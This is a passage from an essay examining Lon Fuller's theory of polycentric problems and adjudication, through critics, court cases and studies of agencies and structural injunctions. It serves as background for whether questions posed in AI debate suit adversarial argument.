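A case that Mbazira discusses shows the difference between the fairness and accuracy readings. Mr Soobramoney, a South African with chronic kidney failure and no chance of recovery, claimed a constitutional right to dialysis at a state hospital, which kept its few machines for patients who could recover. The Constitutional Court upheld the hospital's policy, reasoning that if he were treated, everyone in his position would have to be treated too, at an estimated 60,000 rand a year each. If the court had ordered the treatment, the fairness reading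 would say that it wronged the other patients, who would have lost money or machine time without being heard. On the accuracy reading, the court, having heard only one patient and one health department, would have had no good way of knowing where the money would do the most good. Hearing all the other patients would fix the unfairness, but it might do little for accuracy, since the court would still have to work out the whole budget even if every patient proved his need.

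Much of Fuller's language fits the fairness reading. His test for any task depends on "the meaning of the affected party's participation". In the 1962 paper he says the essence of the rule of law is that people affected by decisions have some guaranteed opportunity to affect them. He also condemns the "rigged award", in which the two sides' representatives secretly agree on the result and stage a hearing to give it authority. He agrees with a fellow arbitrator that the practice would do too much harm in the long run, even if every such award did some immediate public good.

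But when he explains why participation loses its meaning, he turns to accuracy. He says procedural limits exist "to insure as rational a decision as possible". He calls the railway ruling an inept solution because it could cause more deaths than it prevented, which is an objection to the outcome. The museum case shows his concern with accuracy most clearly. Both affected parties are present with able lawyers, and the judge may listen with perfect patience. Their participation fails only because nothing they can prove about one painting is enough for the judge to decide what to do with it.

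The text therefore supports both readings, but the one about accuracy is more basic. Fuller states his test in terms of fairness to the participant, and in his leading example the participant is treated unfairly *because* argument cannot guide the judge to a sound overall division. The aluminium case adds a separate unfairness to people who never get into court. The claim about accuracy, which is the one that bears on AI debate, would hold even if nobody had a right to be heard. It concerns only what argument can do, so a judge may still reach an excellent division through good taste or luck.

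### Eisenberg on responsiveness

Melvin Eisenberg, a law professor at Berkeley, published a refinement of Fuller's argument in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review* as Fuller's essay. In *Participation, Responsiveness, and the Consultative Process* (1978), he identified three obligations a judge must meet for participation to be worth having. The judge must attend to what the parties put forward, explain the decision in a way that replies to it, and reach a decision that is strongly responsive, meaning that it proceeds from the parties' proofs and arguments and is congruent with them.

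This makes Fuller's complaint more exact, because a polycentric problem mainly threatens the third obligation. In the four-painting example, the Metropolitan could prove that it values A more than the Gallery does, but the best division gives A to the Gallery. To reach that division, the judge would have to depart from true arguments about A, though he could still listen carefully and explain his decision.

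Eisenberg's consultative process keeps the obligations to attend and explain but drops strong responsiveness. An official must hear those affected and give them a reasoned reply, but may decide on grounds that none of them raised. The process therefore falls between a trial and a decision by a manager who consults nobody. It also weakens Fuller's claim that only two methods suit polycentric problems. For example, an official with authority over a whole budget might listen to every patient's case before setting all the allocations together.

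A defender of Fuller could answer that he had already allowed for a form of consultation. For setting a wage scale, he preferred a single arbitrator who must submit an award to two named advisers, one for each side, before making it final, but who remains free to disregard them. On this view, consultation is managerial direction with better information, and Fuller objected only to calling it adjudication. The defender could also object that an official who may decide on any ground can listen politely and then do what he had always intended, and the people who spoke will find this hard to prove. Fuller says that participation granted as "a matter of grace, rather than of right" no longer deserves the name of adjudication, and a right merely to be heard and answered comes closer to grace than a right to a decision based on what was said does. If accuracy is the main concern, this drawback matters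 less, and consultation looks like an improvement as long as the official can solve the problem.

### Bone on what kind of theory it was

By the 1990s American lawyers commonly cited Fuller in a different debate, over the role of courts. One camp saw courts as settling private disputes between two parties. The other pointed to what the Harvard professor Abram Chayes had in 1976 called public law litigation, such as suits to reform schools or prisons, in which a judge may supervise an institution for years. Both camps tended to treat Fuller as the theorist of the private dispute. Theil's summary follows this tradition in contrasting two-sided courts with many-sided problems.

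Robert Bone challenged the classification in *Lon Fuller's Theory of Adjudication and the False Dichotomy Between Dispute Resolution and Public Law Models of Litigation* (1995). He read the essay in light of Fuller's wider work on how societies order themselves, and argued that it did not belong to the dispute-settling camp. The essay supports this well. As Mbazira notes, Fuller says that adjudication is more than a means of settling disputes and calls it "a form of social ordering", which guides people who have never been to court but might one day end up there. Fuller's account of precedent, in which judges work out a doctrine together over many cases, also makes little sense if each case concerns only its two parties.

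If Bone is right, the limit on adjudication depends on whether a problem is polycentric, not on whether it is public or private. A suit against a whole prison system may raise an issue that lawyers can argue well, such as whether guards may beat prisoners, while a dispute over a private will may not. Critics who answer Fuller by listing major public cases would then miss his point unless they showed that those cases were polycentric.

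A defender of the more traditional reading of Fuller can point out that the 1962 paper begins its account of suitable cases with opposed parties and a yes-or-no question, "no other interests being directly affected by the outcome". Each party argues for a decision in its own favour, so Fuller plainly has a two-party dispute in mind. The defender may add that Bone's reading changes Fuller's politics more than his argument, because a judge redesigning a prison still has to fit staff, cells and money together, and these depend on one another whatever the suit is called. Fuller was cautious about the redrawing of election districts, a major public question of his day. He counted it as a polycentric problem, and said that this was relevant to whether courts should attempt it but did not decide the matter in advance.

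## The objection that almost every case is polycentric

Fuller would not rule out in advance even having courts redraw election districts, which raises the question of what his argument does rule out. Most of his critics think it rules out far too much. They argue that nearly every ruling has consequences that interact with one another, yet courts handle most cases tolerably well, so interacting consequences can't be what makes a question unfit for a court.

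Theil makes this objection using an environmental case. In 2015 the Hague District Court ordered the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 25 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020, in a case that the Urgenda Foundation had brought under ordinary tort law. Fuller's account suggests that such a case would be hard for a court, because a government can reduce pollution in many ways, from restricting traffic to rebuilding the energy supply, and each affects the case for the others. Theil grants this, but replies that all human actions are causally connected on some level. He thinks people call some effects trivial because human minds are limited, not because the world divides effects that way. So he asks why lawyers raise polycentricity against human rights and environmental claims but not against tax or private law.

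Mbazira finds the same thing in South African constitutional cases. A ruling on how far the state may intrude on one attorney's privacy affects thousands of other attorneys and their clients. Even an order in a criminal trial may force the prosecuting authority to hire more investigators and rearrange its budget. He borrows the American lawyer Richard Epstein's analogy that an auditor who can't correct every abuse in a department's purchasing should still challenge a $5,000 coffee pot.

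Administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies, has even more such cases. Allison (1994), in *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication*, examined Fuller's influence on English and North American lawyers, using the letters Fuller exchanged with other academics about his draft. Allison argues that polycentric disputes are more common, at least in administration, than Fuller or his followers recognised. For example, permission for one supermarket changes the traffic, the trade of nearby shops and the merits of the next application.

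The legal scholar Jeff King uses tax as his main example in *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity* (2008). Courts routinely decide tax disputes, and few people object. Suppose a court holds that employers may deduct the cost of their workers' home internet connections. The state collects less, other employers change how they pay their workers, and ministers must raise another tax or cut spending, which has further effects. Anyone who argues that such effects make housing claims unsuitable for courts has to explain why they don't make tax claims unsuitable too.

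King's book *Judging Social Rights* (2012) still treats polycentricity as one reason for courts to show restraint, to weigh alongside democratic legitimacy, expertise and the need for flexibility. In a review of the book, *Enforcing human rights incrementally*, Wesson reports that King outlines several objections to letting courts enforce rights to such things as housing and health care. Some are easy to answer, such as the objection that social rights cost money, since fair trials and elections do too. Wesson puts polycentricity among the "far more formidable" ones.

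That makes the weight depend on the case. King's *Institutional Approaches to Judicial Restraint* (2008) lists what such approaches emphasise: uncertainty, the fallibility of judges, effects on the wider system, collaboration between branches of government, and deciding in small steps. Uncertainty and wide systemic effects give a court more reason to hold back, but it has less reason if it can move in small steps or share the work with a legislature or agency. King notes that some lawyers use the list to set sharp limits on what judges may review, while others use it to guide judges' discretion and so let them review more. He develops the second approach without taking sides.

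### Tangled consequences and simple questions

The tax example is strong, but it also shows a limit of the objection. In the internet case, the court has to decide what the tax statute means, and the answer does not depend on which tax ministers will choose to raise to fill the gap. A lawyer who shows that Parliament meant "expenses" to include such payments has helped the employer, whatever happens elsewhere. The question is therefore unicentric in Henderson's sense, despite its wide effects.

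The Timken will is different because the parts of the question itself depend on each other, whatever the effects on the art market or the public. Fuller's critics, and many who cite him in support of judicial restraint, tend to treat wide repercussions and interdependent issues alike, and Fuller encouraged this by moving freely between them. The objection seriously weakens the claim that courts should avoid questions with wide repercussions, but it has much less force against the claim that arguing over one part of a question cannot settle that part when the answer depends on the others.

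Theil's most striking example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the United States Supreme Court held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. The case concerned the enrolment of a few named children, but the ruling reached every state law that required segregated schools. Theil argues that Fuller's theory implies the Court exceeded its authority, although the result was morally sound. But both sides could argue directly about whether a state may separate children by race, and the answer doesn't depend on bus routes or classroom sizes, as the design of a new system of school places for a district would. A defender of Fuller can therefore accept the ruling and doubt only whether courts are suited to designing the remedy.

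The Dutch ruling can be divided in a similar way. The court required an emissions cut of 25 per cent, the bottom of the 25 to 40 per cent range that climate scientists had given for developed countries, and left the choice of measures to the government. The figure still involved other considerations, since how fast a country should cut its emissions depends partly on how hard the cuts are to make. But the parties could argue from an outside standard, and the judges were never asked to choose the mix of measures, which was the most interdependent part of the problem.

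Courts can keep a question simple by refusing to consider the consequences of the answer, but those consequences are sometimes the best reasons for deciding one way rather than another. A tax judge can usually say that Parliament has already weighed the consequences. A judge who has to decide whether a hospital acted "reasonably" can't say this as easily, because what is reasonable for one patient depends on what the others need.

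### Precedent and people who were never heard

Theil also argues from precedent. A common-law ruling controls later disputes, so it binds many people who had no way of influencing it. If courts shouldn't bind people they haven't heard, the whole common-law system is at fault. Yet Theil says this system has dealt with polycentric issues for centuries without necessarily suffering the failures Fuller described.

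Fuller's account of flexible precedent offers an answer. Suppose a court holds a shop liable when a customer slips on a wet floor. Later cases involve a customer who spilled the water herself, and then a market stall in the rain. The people in these cases had no say in the first one, but each can now argue that the rule shouldn't apply to them, and the court can restate it. Their hearing comes late and the odds are somewhat against them, but it is better than no hearing. The court also learns about effects that nobody could have described at the first trial.

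This works only if the unforeseen effects come back to court. A shopkeeper with a large bill will sue or defend, but a hundred thousand customers who each pay a few pence more for groceries probably will not, and a person who was never offered a job because a rule made hiring riskier may not know it. The court also needs time and the freedom to change course. Courts could correct mistakes about wet floors through later cases over thirty years, but an emissions target due in five years leaves little time for a second attempt.

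Even when these conditions hold, the court corrects its doctrine one case at a time, which is the method that got stuck in the four-painting example. The court may settle on rules that no small change can improve, even though a different set would do better. A legislature can at least replace the whole set at once. So flexible precedent is a better answer to the complaint about unheard people than to the complaint about poor results.

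### Whether "a matter of degree" gives a threshold

Fuller also replied that the question is when polycentric elements become significant and predominant. Roach (2016), in *Polycentricity and Queue Jumping in Public Law Remedies*, thinks most contemporary commentators miss this and read Fuller as simply hostile to courts that order complex remedies. Roach reads Fuller as allowing courts to engage cautiously with polycentric issues if they rely on negotiation between the parties and on the expertise of the legislature and the executive.

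This makes Fuller's view more reasonable but harder to apply, as two English cases cited by Allison show. In *Launchbury v. Morgans* (1972), a husband borrowed his wife's car, spent the evening drinking and asked a friend to drive, and the friend crashed. The injured passengers sued the wife. The House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to extend car owners' liability to cover her, partly because judges were badly placed to work out the effects on motor insurance. Three years later, in *Miliangos v. George Frank*, the same court let a Swiss seller recover his price in Swiss francs after the pound had fallen. The decision changed a rule that traders and banks had relied on, and Lord Simon, dissenting, thought such a reform needed wider advice than a court could get. Both decisions can be defended, but someone who knew only that polycentricity is a matter of degree could not have predicted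 either.

Used that way, "predominantly polycentric" comes close to being a label for a conclusion the judges had reached on other grounds. Theil's complaint about selective use is similar. If lawyers find polycentricity in housing cases but never in tax cases, their use of the word may reflect what they think of housing rights.

A vague standard can still be meaningful, however. Courts apply "reasonable care" every day without a numerical threshold. They can do this because people who disagree about the hard cases agree on how to rank many others, and on what would make a given case better or worse. Fuller's examples can also be ranked. Most people would accept that assigning all eleven football positions is more polycentric than choosing among the applicants for one posted vacancy, and that a claim for a broken arm is less polycentric than either.

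The ranking suggests a test that Fuller did not state, which is whether the best answer to one part of a problem would change if the other parts were settled differently. In the four-painting example, suppose all four bonuses are the same size. M values painting A one point more than G does, so if the bonus is below one point, A should go to M whoever has B. If the bonus is above one point, A should go to whichever museum has B. The best overall division also changes when the bonus passes one point, because giving each painting to the museum that values it more yields 20, while keeping the pairs together yields 18 plus twice the bonus.

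So in a problem this small, the degree reply does give a threshold. The connections predominate when they are strong enough to reverse the answers the separate reasons would give. If no way of settling the other parts reverses the answer on any one part, a judge can decide the parts separately without loss. If some ways do, deciding them separately may still give the right result, so the test is conservative.

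Before the main hearing, a judge could ask each side whether its argument on one point would hold if the other points were decided differently. For the railway crossing the answer is probably yes, since one underpass hardly affects the case for the next. The test helps little with the aluminium price, because nobody can list the other parts of the problem or say which ways of settling them are plausible. The answers may also be self-serving, since the side that expects to lose a hearing will tend to say that everything is connected to everything else.

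The test therefore reduces the need for judgment but does not remove it. Someone must decide which alternatives are realistic, and in a large problem that may require much of the knowledge the hearing was supposed to provide. The test's advantage over "significant and predominant" is that two people can apply it before they know who should win, then compare their answers.

### A limit on one kind of court

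Another response to the pervasiveness of polycentric disputes is to change how courts work. Under Fuller's definition of adjudication, the parties present the evidence and arguments, as in the American and English trials he knew. Allison considers the alternative of a more active judge, drawing on John Langbein's *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), which praises German courts because the judge leads the fact-gathering, and on an essay by J.A. Jolowicz about adversarial and inquisitorial approaches. On this view, some of the limits Fuller found arise because the judge is passive and knows only what two opponents choose to tell him. A court that can call its own experts and ask about matters neither side raised could go further in deciding polycentric disputes, so an English court without those powers has more reason for restraint.

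Fuller, whom Mbazira quotes at some length on this point, preferred a passive judge because he thought a person who investigates a case alone tends to see a familiar pattern early and label the case accordingly. The label often starts as an honest attempt to bring order to the hearing, but evidence that fits it then makes a strong impression, and evidence against it gets less attention. Fuller thought that only opposing advocates could keep the judge's mind open long enough to explore what was peculiar about the case.

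If that is right, an investigating judge gains information about the other parts of a problem but loses some protection against deciding too soon. The exchange looks worthwhile for a problem like the Timken will, and worse when the question can stand alone and the main danger is a hasty answer. The parts of the problem also remain interdependent, however well informed the judge is. She can find out what A is worth in each combination, but she still has to search the combinations, and the parties still need some way to respond to the one she chooses.

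### Courts compared with whom

So far the argument has been about courts alone. Their failings on polycentric problems justify giving the decision to someone else only if there is evidence that a legislature, an agency or a market does better on the same problem.

The alternatives to courts also have well-known failings. Mbazira notes that poor and unorganised people often go unheard in politics, and that governments usually design policies in the abstract and apply them without first testing them on practical problems. A court at least sees a real person with a problem that policymakers may never have considered. Theil says the alternatives had already failed in *Brown*, because many segregated states worked to keep black citizens from registering to vote. He adds that the most persuasive advocates of leaving contested rights to legislatures assume that citizens take part in politics on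 roughly equal terms, so even their theory would generally support the ruling.

British judges often rely on a comparison of this kind when they defer to ministers. *Market constitutionalism and social rights* (Kivotidis, 2025) discusses a 2015 challenge to a cap on household welfare benefits, set at the net median earnings of working households. The United Kingdom Supreme Court heard the case but gave weight to the judgment of government and Parliament on social and economic policy, and asked only whether the measure was manifestly without a reasonable foundation. This test replaces a large budgetary question with a small one that lawyers can argue. However, a court applying it will correct only the worst mistakes, and the result is only as good as the institution to which the court defers.

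Kivotidis sees a contradiction here, because the outlook that keeps judges out of economic policy also doubts that elected bodies should allocate resources, which leaves the market to do it. He writes from the perspective of critical political economy, and a defender of Fuller, who openly named managers and bargaining as the alternatives, need not share the outlook he criticizes. But Kivotidis has found a real gap in many arguments for judicial restraint. Anyone who argues that courts should not decide needs to say who should, because it may turn out that nobody does.

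Theil found no clear evidence that courts do worse than rival institutions, but hardly anyone has measured this, so courts could still be much worse. A fair comparison would be hard to make because each institution receives different problems. Courts often receive a dispute after politics has failed to settle it, so their record may look bad because their cases are hard, or good because the situation was already very bad when they took over. Even a reliable finding that courts do no worse than legislatures would not show that either does well.

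### Factors for testing a question

Wide repercussions are so common that they do not show a question is unsuited to argument. Six narrower factors, drawn partly from Fuller and his critics and partly from the examples above, are better evidence of whether a particular question is suitable.

1. Reversal. Would the best answer on one part change under plausible ways of settling the others? If not, the parts can be argued separately however many there are.
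2. A standard that already settles the trade-offs. A tax judge can leave the state's budget alone because a statute has dealt with it. Without such a standard, the decider has to weigh the consequences too.
3. The number of complete answers. Lawyers can argue a handful of complete answers one against another, but not many thousands, unless somebody first reduces them to a few.
4. Whether the affected people and relevant considerations can be listed before the answer is known. The museums could be, and the users of aluminium could not.
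5. Correction. Mistakes matter less when they come to light, when someone has a reason to complain about them, and when a change of course is cheap.
6. The available alternatives. How well would another person or procedure do on the same question, and what would happen if nobody decided it?

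## What happened when courts and agencies took on polycentric questions

By the early 1970s, American agencies and federal courts were deciding many polycentric questions, and lawyers had begun to report how it went.

### Hearings at the federal agencies

Congress had required many federal agencies to hold something close to a trial before they licensed a power plant, approved a merger or set a rate. Witnesses testified, lawyers cross-examined them, and the agency had to base its decision on the hearing record. Boyer (1972), in *Alternatives to Administrative Trial-Type Hearings*, asked whether this procedure suited polycentric problems. Boyer, a government lawyer, began the work as a staff report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. He relied on agency records, court rulings and practitioners' accounts rather than timing a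 sample of hearings, so his evidence shows what went wrong in particular proceedings better than how often it did.

His largest example was the Rock Island railway merger case. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, had 14 applications to consider, and other companies petitioned to be included. Every important railway west of the Mississippi took part. By September 1971 the record held almost 50,000 pages of testimony, more than 1,700 exhibits running to about 100,000 pages, and nearly 5,500 pages of briefs. By contrast, a Federal Trade Commission case against a career school took sixteen days, with 52 witnesses and 1,810 pages of testimony.

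The merger case was polycentric, because each railway's gains or losses depended on which others the commission merged. But the case was also very large, so we can't tell from the long record which feature made it long. Boyer's reports from lawyers are better evidence. An agency that must serve the "public interest" can weigh almost any factor, and the lawyers could not tell in advance which factors would count. The prudent ones put in evidence on all of them, and some were tempted to approach the decision-makers in private. At the Civil Aeronautics Board, which allocated airline routes, members commonly chose an outcome and then had a professional writer supply the reasons, so even when the opinion was thorough, the decision had not come from the parties' arguments.

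Boyer considered whether all this came from a lack of clear standards. He thought general principles could solve most agency problems if society had ranked its values and scientists understood every relevant factor. That seems too hopeful, judging by one of his own examples, a power plant that can kill fish by discharging hot water into a river. Cooling towers protect the fish but are ugly and expensive, so requiring them reopens the questions of scenery and cost. Even if everyone agreed on the value of the fish, the view and the electricity, the agency would still have to consider the three together.

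The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear plants, first tried to avoid such comparisons. Under its rules, a plant that met the state's water quality standards had done enough to protect the water. A hearing can easily decide whether a plant meets those standards, and the commission had changed the problem openly and in advance. But in the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* case, a federal appeals court rejected the rule. It held that a new environmental statute required the commission to weigh the costs and benefits of each plant as a whole, so a plant that met the state standards might still have to do more to protect the water.

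The commission then issued draft guides in 1972 that broke a plant's environmental effects into small subjects for the applicant to study. Boyer estimated that complying with the half-page section on ecology would take several years of one person's work. Each subject gave a determined opponent another point to dispute, and the studies still did not show how to combine their results.

### Cross-examination and delay

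Boyer found opinion on cross-examination sharply and often bitterly divided. Its critics thought it slow, expensive and poor at exposing mistakes in expert testimony. It also put some experts off. The scientists who rated the effectiveness of drugs for the Food and Drug Administration did not have to testify about their reports, and many would probably have refused the work otherwise. Supporters replied that a lawyer's questions can separate salesmanship from firm opinion and bring out the "ifs" and "buts" that an expert left out of a written statement. An expert who expects questions may also take more care beforehand.

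Boyer had no measurements that could settle the matter, and both sides may have been right. Questioning can expose a weak assumption in a forecast of how many fish will die, but it does much less to help an agency weigh those deaths against the price of electricity.

Cross-examination also helped people who could not afford their own experts. When a local group opposed a project, perhaps only one or two government scientists had ever studied the site, and questioning them closely was the group's best chance.

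Some of the delay was deliberate. Before a reactor hearing began, the commission's staff, the applicant and an advisory committee on safety had negotiated the plant's safety features at length. By the time the public could take part, nobody who had worked on the plan wanted to change it. Opponents often saw the hearing as a "stacked deck" and tried to delay it instead of trying to improve the plant. The electricity companies complained that opponents used the threat of a long hearing to extract concessions, such as cooling towers, that the companies thought were not worth the cost.

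This kind of delay can happen even in a case that is not polycentric, if an opponent gains by waiting and the procedure allows it. Interdependence makes delay easier because the opponent can always raise one more connected issue. But much of the trouble in reactor licensing came from holding the hearing after the real decisions had been made. An earlier hearing would have removed some of that trouble, even though the problem would have been just as polycentric.

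The hearings did some good as a check. The commission's licensing boards usually had two technical experts and a chairman experienced in hearings. When nobody opposed a licence, the board picked out particular safety questions and tested how well the staff and the applicant had handled them. Boyer quotes one observer who thought such a hearing could do little more than inform the public and "make the staff and the applicant do their homework".

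Boyer also looked at the Army Corps of Engineers, which planned dams and other water projects by something close to managerial direction, without trials. A district engineer surveyed the site, which took four and a half years on average, and then successively higher officials reviewed his plan. The average project took nearly 18 years from inception to completion, including construction. It would be unfair to compare that with the length of a hearing, but working without trials clearly did not make the process quick. Economists also criticised the Corps for methods that favoured people who stood to gain from larger projects.

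A form of contract worked better, according to the administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, whom Boyer quotes. Under a 1938 statute, committees recommended minimum wages for particular industries. Each of the 70 committees had equal numbers of members representing employers, employees and the public, and needed a two-thirds vote. The official in charge could accept or reject a recommendation but not change it. Davis thought this arrangement combined bargaining with expert advice very successfully. Setting wages was also one of Fuller's own examples of a polycentric problem. Boyer was less sure that the arrangement would work elsewhere, because two groups could repeatedly outvote the third, and in a pollution dispute nobody could say in advance which interests deserved seats.

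He recommended a mixture in which agencies could use bargaining or expert study before a hearing, and let a party litigate some issues only after showing good reason to.

### Chayes on public law litigation

Federal trial judges were meanwhile hearing cases about segregated schools, prisons and mental hospitals. In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation*, Chayes (1976) argued that such cases did not fit the usual picture of a lawsuit. He listed five features of that picture, which he admitted were overdrawn, and showed how the newer cases departed from each.

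| The traditional lawsuit | Public law litigation |
|---|---|
| Two opponents, one of whom wins | Many parties and interests, which may change during the case |
| An inquiry into past events | A prediction of how different policies would work |
| A remedy that follows from the wrong, such as money equal to the loss | A remedy that the judge and the parties design for the future |
| A judgment that affects only the parties and ends the case | An order that affects many absent people and keeps the court involved |
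| A passive judge who leaves the issues and the facts to the parties | A judge who organises the case and looks for information |

In Norwalk, Connecticut, the court treated black and Puerto Rican parents as a single class of plaintiffs in a school case. The parents then split over whether to continue an integration plan that bused only minority pupils. Some asked to join the case as defendants, but the judge refused. In a Georgia case, the judge made a surprise visit to see conditions for himself, which would be unusual in an ordinary trial.

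These cases centred on the decree, the order a court makes after the argument over who was in the wrong. Lawyers now often call an order that reorganises an institution over years a structural injunction. Courts came to use such orders because simpler ones did not help. Chayes points out that if a mental patient proves that a hospital has denied him treatment, it is no use ordering the superintendent to "cease to deny" it. Somebody has to decide what treatment the hospital will provide, who will provide it and how the court will know that it has been provided.

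The law reports gave little information about how judges wrote these orders, so Chayes put together a typical sequence:

1. The court finds that the institution has broken the law.
2. The judge asks the parties to agree on a plan, or asks one side to draft it. This is often the defendant, who knows the institution best.
3. The parties bargain. Each gives some ground, because the judge will decide whatever they leave unsettled and might choose something worse for both.
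4. If they can't agree, or if their agreement neglects other people, the judge brings in outsiders. These may be experts, advisory committees or "masters", whom the court appoints to gather information and propose solutions.
5. The judge issues the order and keeps the case open. Disputes about compliance go through the same process again.

Chayes thought the bargaining answered part of Fuller's objection. An outsider who reorganizes a complicated institution by command may damage relationships he doesn't understand, and people who helped write a plan are more likely to follow it willingly. But if the bargaining succeeded, that also supports Fuller, because the judge left the interdependent part of the problem to contract, as Fuller had recommended, and used the threat of a ruling to make the parties bargain.

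### Alabama's mental hospitals

*Wyatt v. Stickney* shows how long such a case could last. It began in 1970, when employees of a state mental hospital in Alabama sued to resist cuts in the mental health budget, but it became a case about the patients. In 1971 the federal judge, Frank Johnson, ruled that people the state confined for treatment had a constitutional right to receive it, and he let the state propose its own standards. When the state's efforts were inadequate, he took evidence from outside experts and from organisations that had joined the case as advisers to the court.

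His 1972 orders set detailed standards, including how many staff of each kind a hospital needed for every 250 patients. He also appointed committees to watch over the patients' rights. An appeals court upheld part of the result in 1974 and left other parts undecided.

A ratio of staff to patients can be checked, but a state can meet it either by hiring staff or by discharging patients. Whether discharge is good for a patient depends on the care available outside the hospital, and that care competes with the hospital for money. The number of patients in Alabama's state hospitals fell greatly during the case, which the court closed in 2003, thirty-three years after it began.

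Neither the fall in patient numbers nor the length of the case shows whether its admirers or its critics are right. Admirers can say that the court forced the state to treat people it had neglected, and that only a court would have kept up the pressure for so long. But state hospitals emptied across the country in those decades, including in states under no such order. The length of the case might mean that the order failed for thirty years, or that the state improved only while a judge was watching.

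In *Litigation, Bargaining, and Regulation*, Schuck used suits against state mental hospitals to show that a court may not hear from everyone its decision affects. Taxpayers fund the hospitals, and the money might otherwise pay for other services, such as health care for the elderly, but nobody in the case has to represent taxpayers or the people who need those services. He added that nobody knew what counted as proper treatment for mentally ill people in institutions, beyond a minimum, or how to make sure that discharging them would not put them at serious risk.

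Schuck's point about ignorance applies equally to a governor or a legislature, so it shows that an order with precise figures may imply more confidence than anyone should have, but not that a court was the wrong body to decide. His point about missing groups is harder to answer, because a legislature at least has to consider the hospitals and the elderly in the same budget.

He also noticed that legislators who privately want better hospitals may find it easier to vote for money a court has demanded than to propose a tax themselves. He regarded this as shifting responsibility to the court. But this political cover may have been the main thing the court could offer patients whom the legislature had ignored for decades.

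### Two-track remedies and experimentalist courts

Later writers tried to keep the useful parts of this practice while limiting or redefining the judge's role. Roach reads Fuller as permitting cautious work on polycentric issues, but also thinks later commentators were unwise to dismiss Fuller's concern for the integrity of adjudication. In Roach's view, protecting that integrity means that people who win a case should receive something tangible. Otherwise, a prisoner might prove that the state denied him medical care, wait years while the court and the state reorganised the prison system, and get nothing himself. Roach treats a California prison case as a warning against courts taking on too many polycentric problems at once.

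Roach therefore proposes that courts work on two tracks. They would give the individual claimant a remedy where possible, and deal with the wider problem more cautiously, by methods that leave much of the design to the government. In Canada, for example, a court can declare a law unconstitutional but leave it in force for a time so that the legislature can replace it, as the Supreme Court of Canada did in *Chaoulli*, a case about private health insurance in Quebec. A court can also keep a case open after giving judgment. In *Doucet-Boudreau*, a judge ordered Nova Scotia to provide French-language schools and had the government report back to him on its progress. Roach regrets that Canadian courts have since partly retreated from that decision.

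The proposal works well when the individual remedy takes nothing from anybody else. If a guard has beaten a prisoner, the court can award the prisoner money now and leave the training of guards to the slower track. The proposal is less helpful when a patient wants scarce treatment, like the dialysis that Mr Soobramoney sought in South Africa. The individual remedy is then part of the polycentric problem, because treating one patient at once may delay another who needs it more. Critics call this queue jumping, and Roach's article is partly a response to them.

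Dorf (2003), in *Legal Indeterminacy and Institutional Design*, proposed changing the court more thoroughly. Drawing on work with Charles Sabel, he argued that lawyers had wrongly assumed that each public institution has fixed goals and methods. For example, a court told to reduce nonviolent crime may find that it can make progress only by dealing with drug addiction. The legislature may then redefine the problem, the court tries again, and the new results lead to another revision. Dorf called courts that work this way "experimentalist" and described them as always in transition. He thought they could address broad social problems without taking over prisons, schools and police forces.

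Dorf's model is partly the problem-solving court, which had spread quickly in the United States. In a drug court, the judge sends offenders to treatment and sees them regularly to check their progress. Dorf acknowledges that such bodies are courts in name but resemble decentralised administrative agencies more than conventional courts, so he already largely accepts the criticism that they have stopped adjudicating.

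Experimentalism suits polycentric problems better than a single judgment does, because nobody has to foresee every repercussion. But it only works if results are quick and clear enough to learn from. A drug court can find out within weeks that someone has relapsed, whereas the effects of a new plan for a city's schools may take ten years to appear, by which time much else will have changed. Revising the goal also makes failure harder to recognise. If a court set out to reduce crime but now measures addiction, someone should still track crime. A court that makes only small changes can get stuck, as in the four-painting example, unless rethinking the goal leads it to try a larger change.

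### Whether the courts abandoned adjudication

Critics and defenders agree about much of what the judges did. Chayes himself wrote that the trial judge had become "a policy planner and manager". He also wrote that a traditional lawyer would recognize such a proceeding as a lawsuit by little besides the courtroom and the judge's title, but he then withdrew that remark as too sensational. Fuller had predicted that judges with polycentric cases would work outside the hearing, and a judge in Louisville, Kentucky, did almost exactly that. He drafted a school desegregation plan in an informal working conference with school officials and the plaintiffs' lawyer, and held no formal hearings on it.

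Schuck concludes that courts that continue in this way must eventually undermine the pretence that they are adjudicating, and lose their special claim to administer rational justice. Boyer reports a similar complaint from some critics of the agencies, who thought that the appearance of a trial hid political choices from the public and so made those choices harder to challenge through politics.

Chayes's defence is partly historical. All the devices he described were familiar in equity, the branch of Anglo-American law where judges had long had flexible remedies. Between 1870 and 1933 federal judges reorganised more than 1,000 railways by appointing receivers to run them, so by the time Chayes wrote, judges had been managing large, complicated organisations for a century. Fuller accepted that courts supervised insolvent businesses but did not count this as adjudication. The history shows that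 judges can do such work without losing public respect, which matters for Schuck's prediction, but it does not affect Fuller's definition of adjudication.

The name of the procedure matters less than whether the people affected kept a guaranteed way of influencing the decision. In Norwalk, the dissenting parents were not allowed to join as defendants, so they had to depend on representatives they disagreed with. Dissenters in Atlanta had more opportunity to influence the decision. Representatives of the black children, the school board and a committee of black and white citizens agreed on a plan to integrate the schools. The trial judge approved it in 1973, apparently because the plaintiffs had helped write it and most of them accepted it. Opponents appealed, arguing that the plan provided too little busing and did too little to bring white children into black schools. The appeals court heard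 them and rejected the challenge in 1975, noting that black officials now controlled the school administration and that there was little chance of further segregation.

The Atlanta objectors lost, but they had a complete plan to argue against. Bargaining had reduced a vast number of possible school systems to one proposal, and a court could sensibly hear arguments for and against it. That answers part of Fuller's worry about participation. It doesn't show that the plan was good, and the appeals court did not have to decide whether a different plan would have been better for the children.

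Both sides have weak evidence on that last kind of question. Chayes presented his account as preliminary hypotheses with little more than "impressionistic documentation", and Schuck's objections are mostly arguments about what courts are likely to get wrong.

Boyer mentions a New Jersey study that tested whether compulsory conferences before trial would speed up ordinary negligence cases by comparing them with similar cases that had no conference. The conferences saved no time, but they unintentionally increased the amounts that plaintiffs recovered. Testing structural injunctions the same way would mean putting some unlawful prisons under court orders and leaving similar ones as they were. A judge who has found that a prison is breaking the law can't leave it alone for the sake of comparison.

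## Whether the value and strategy questions put to AI debate are polycentric

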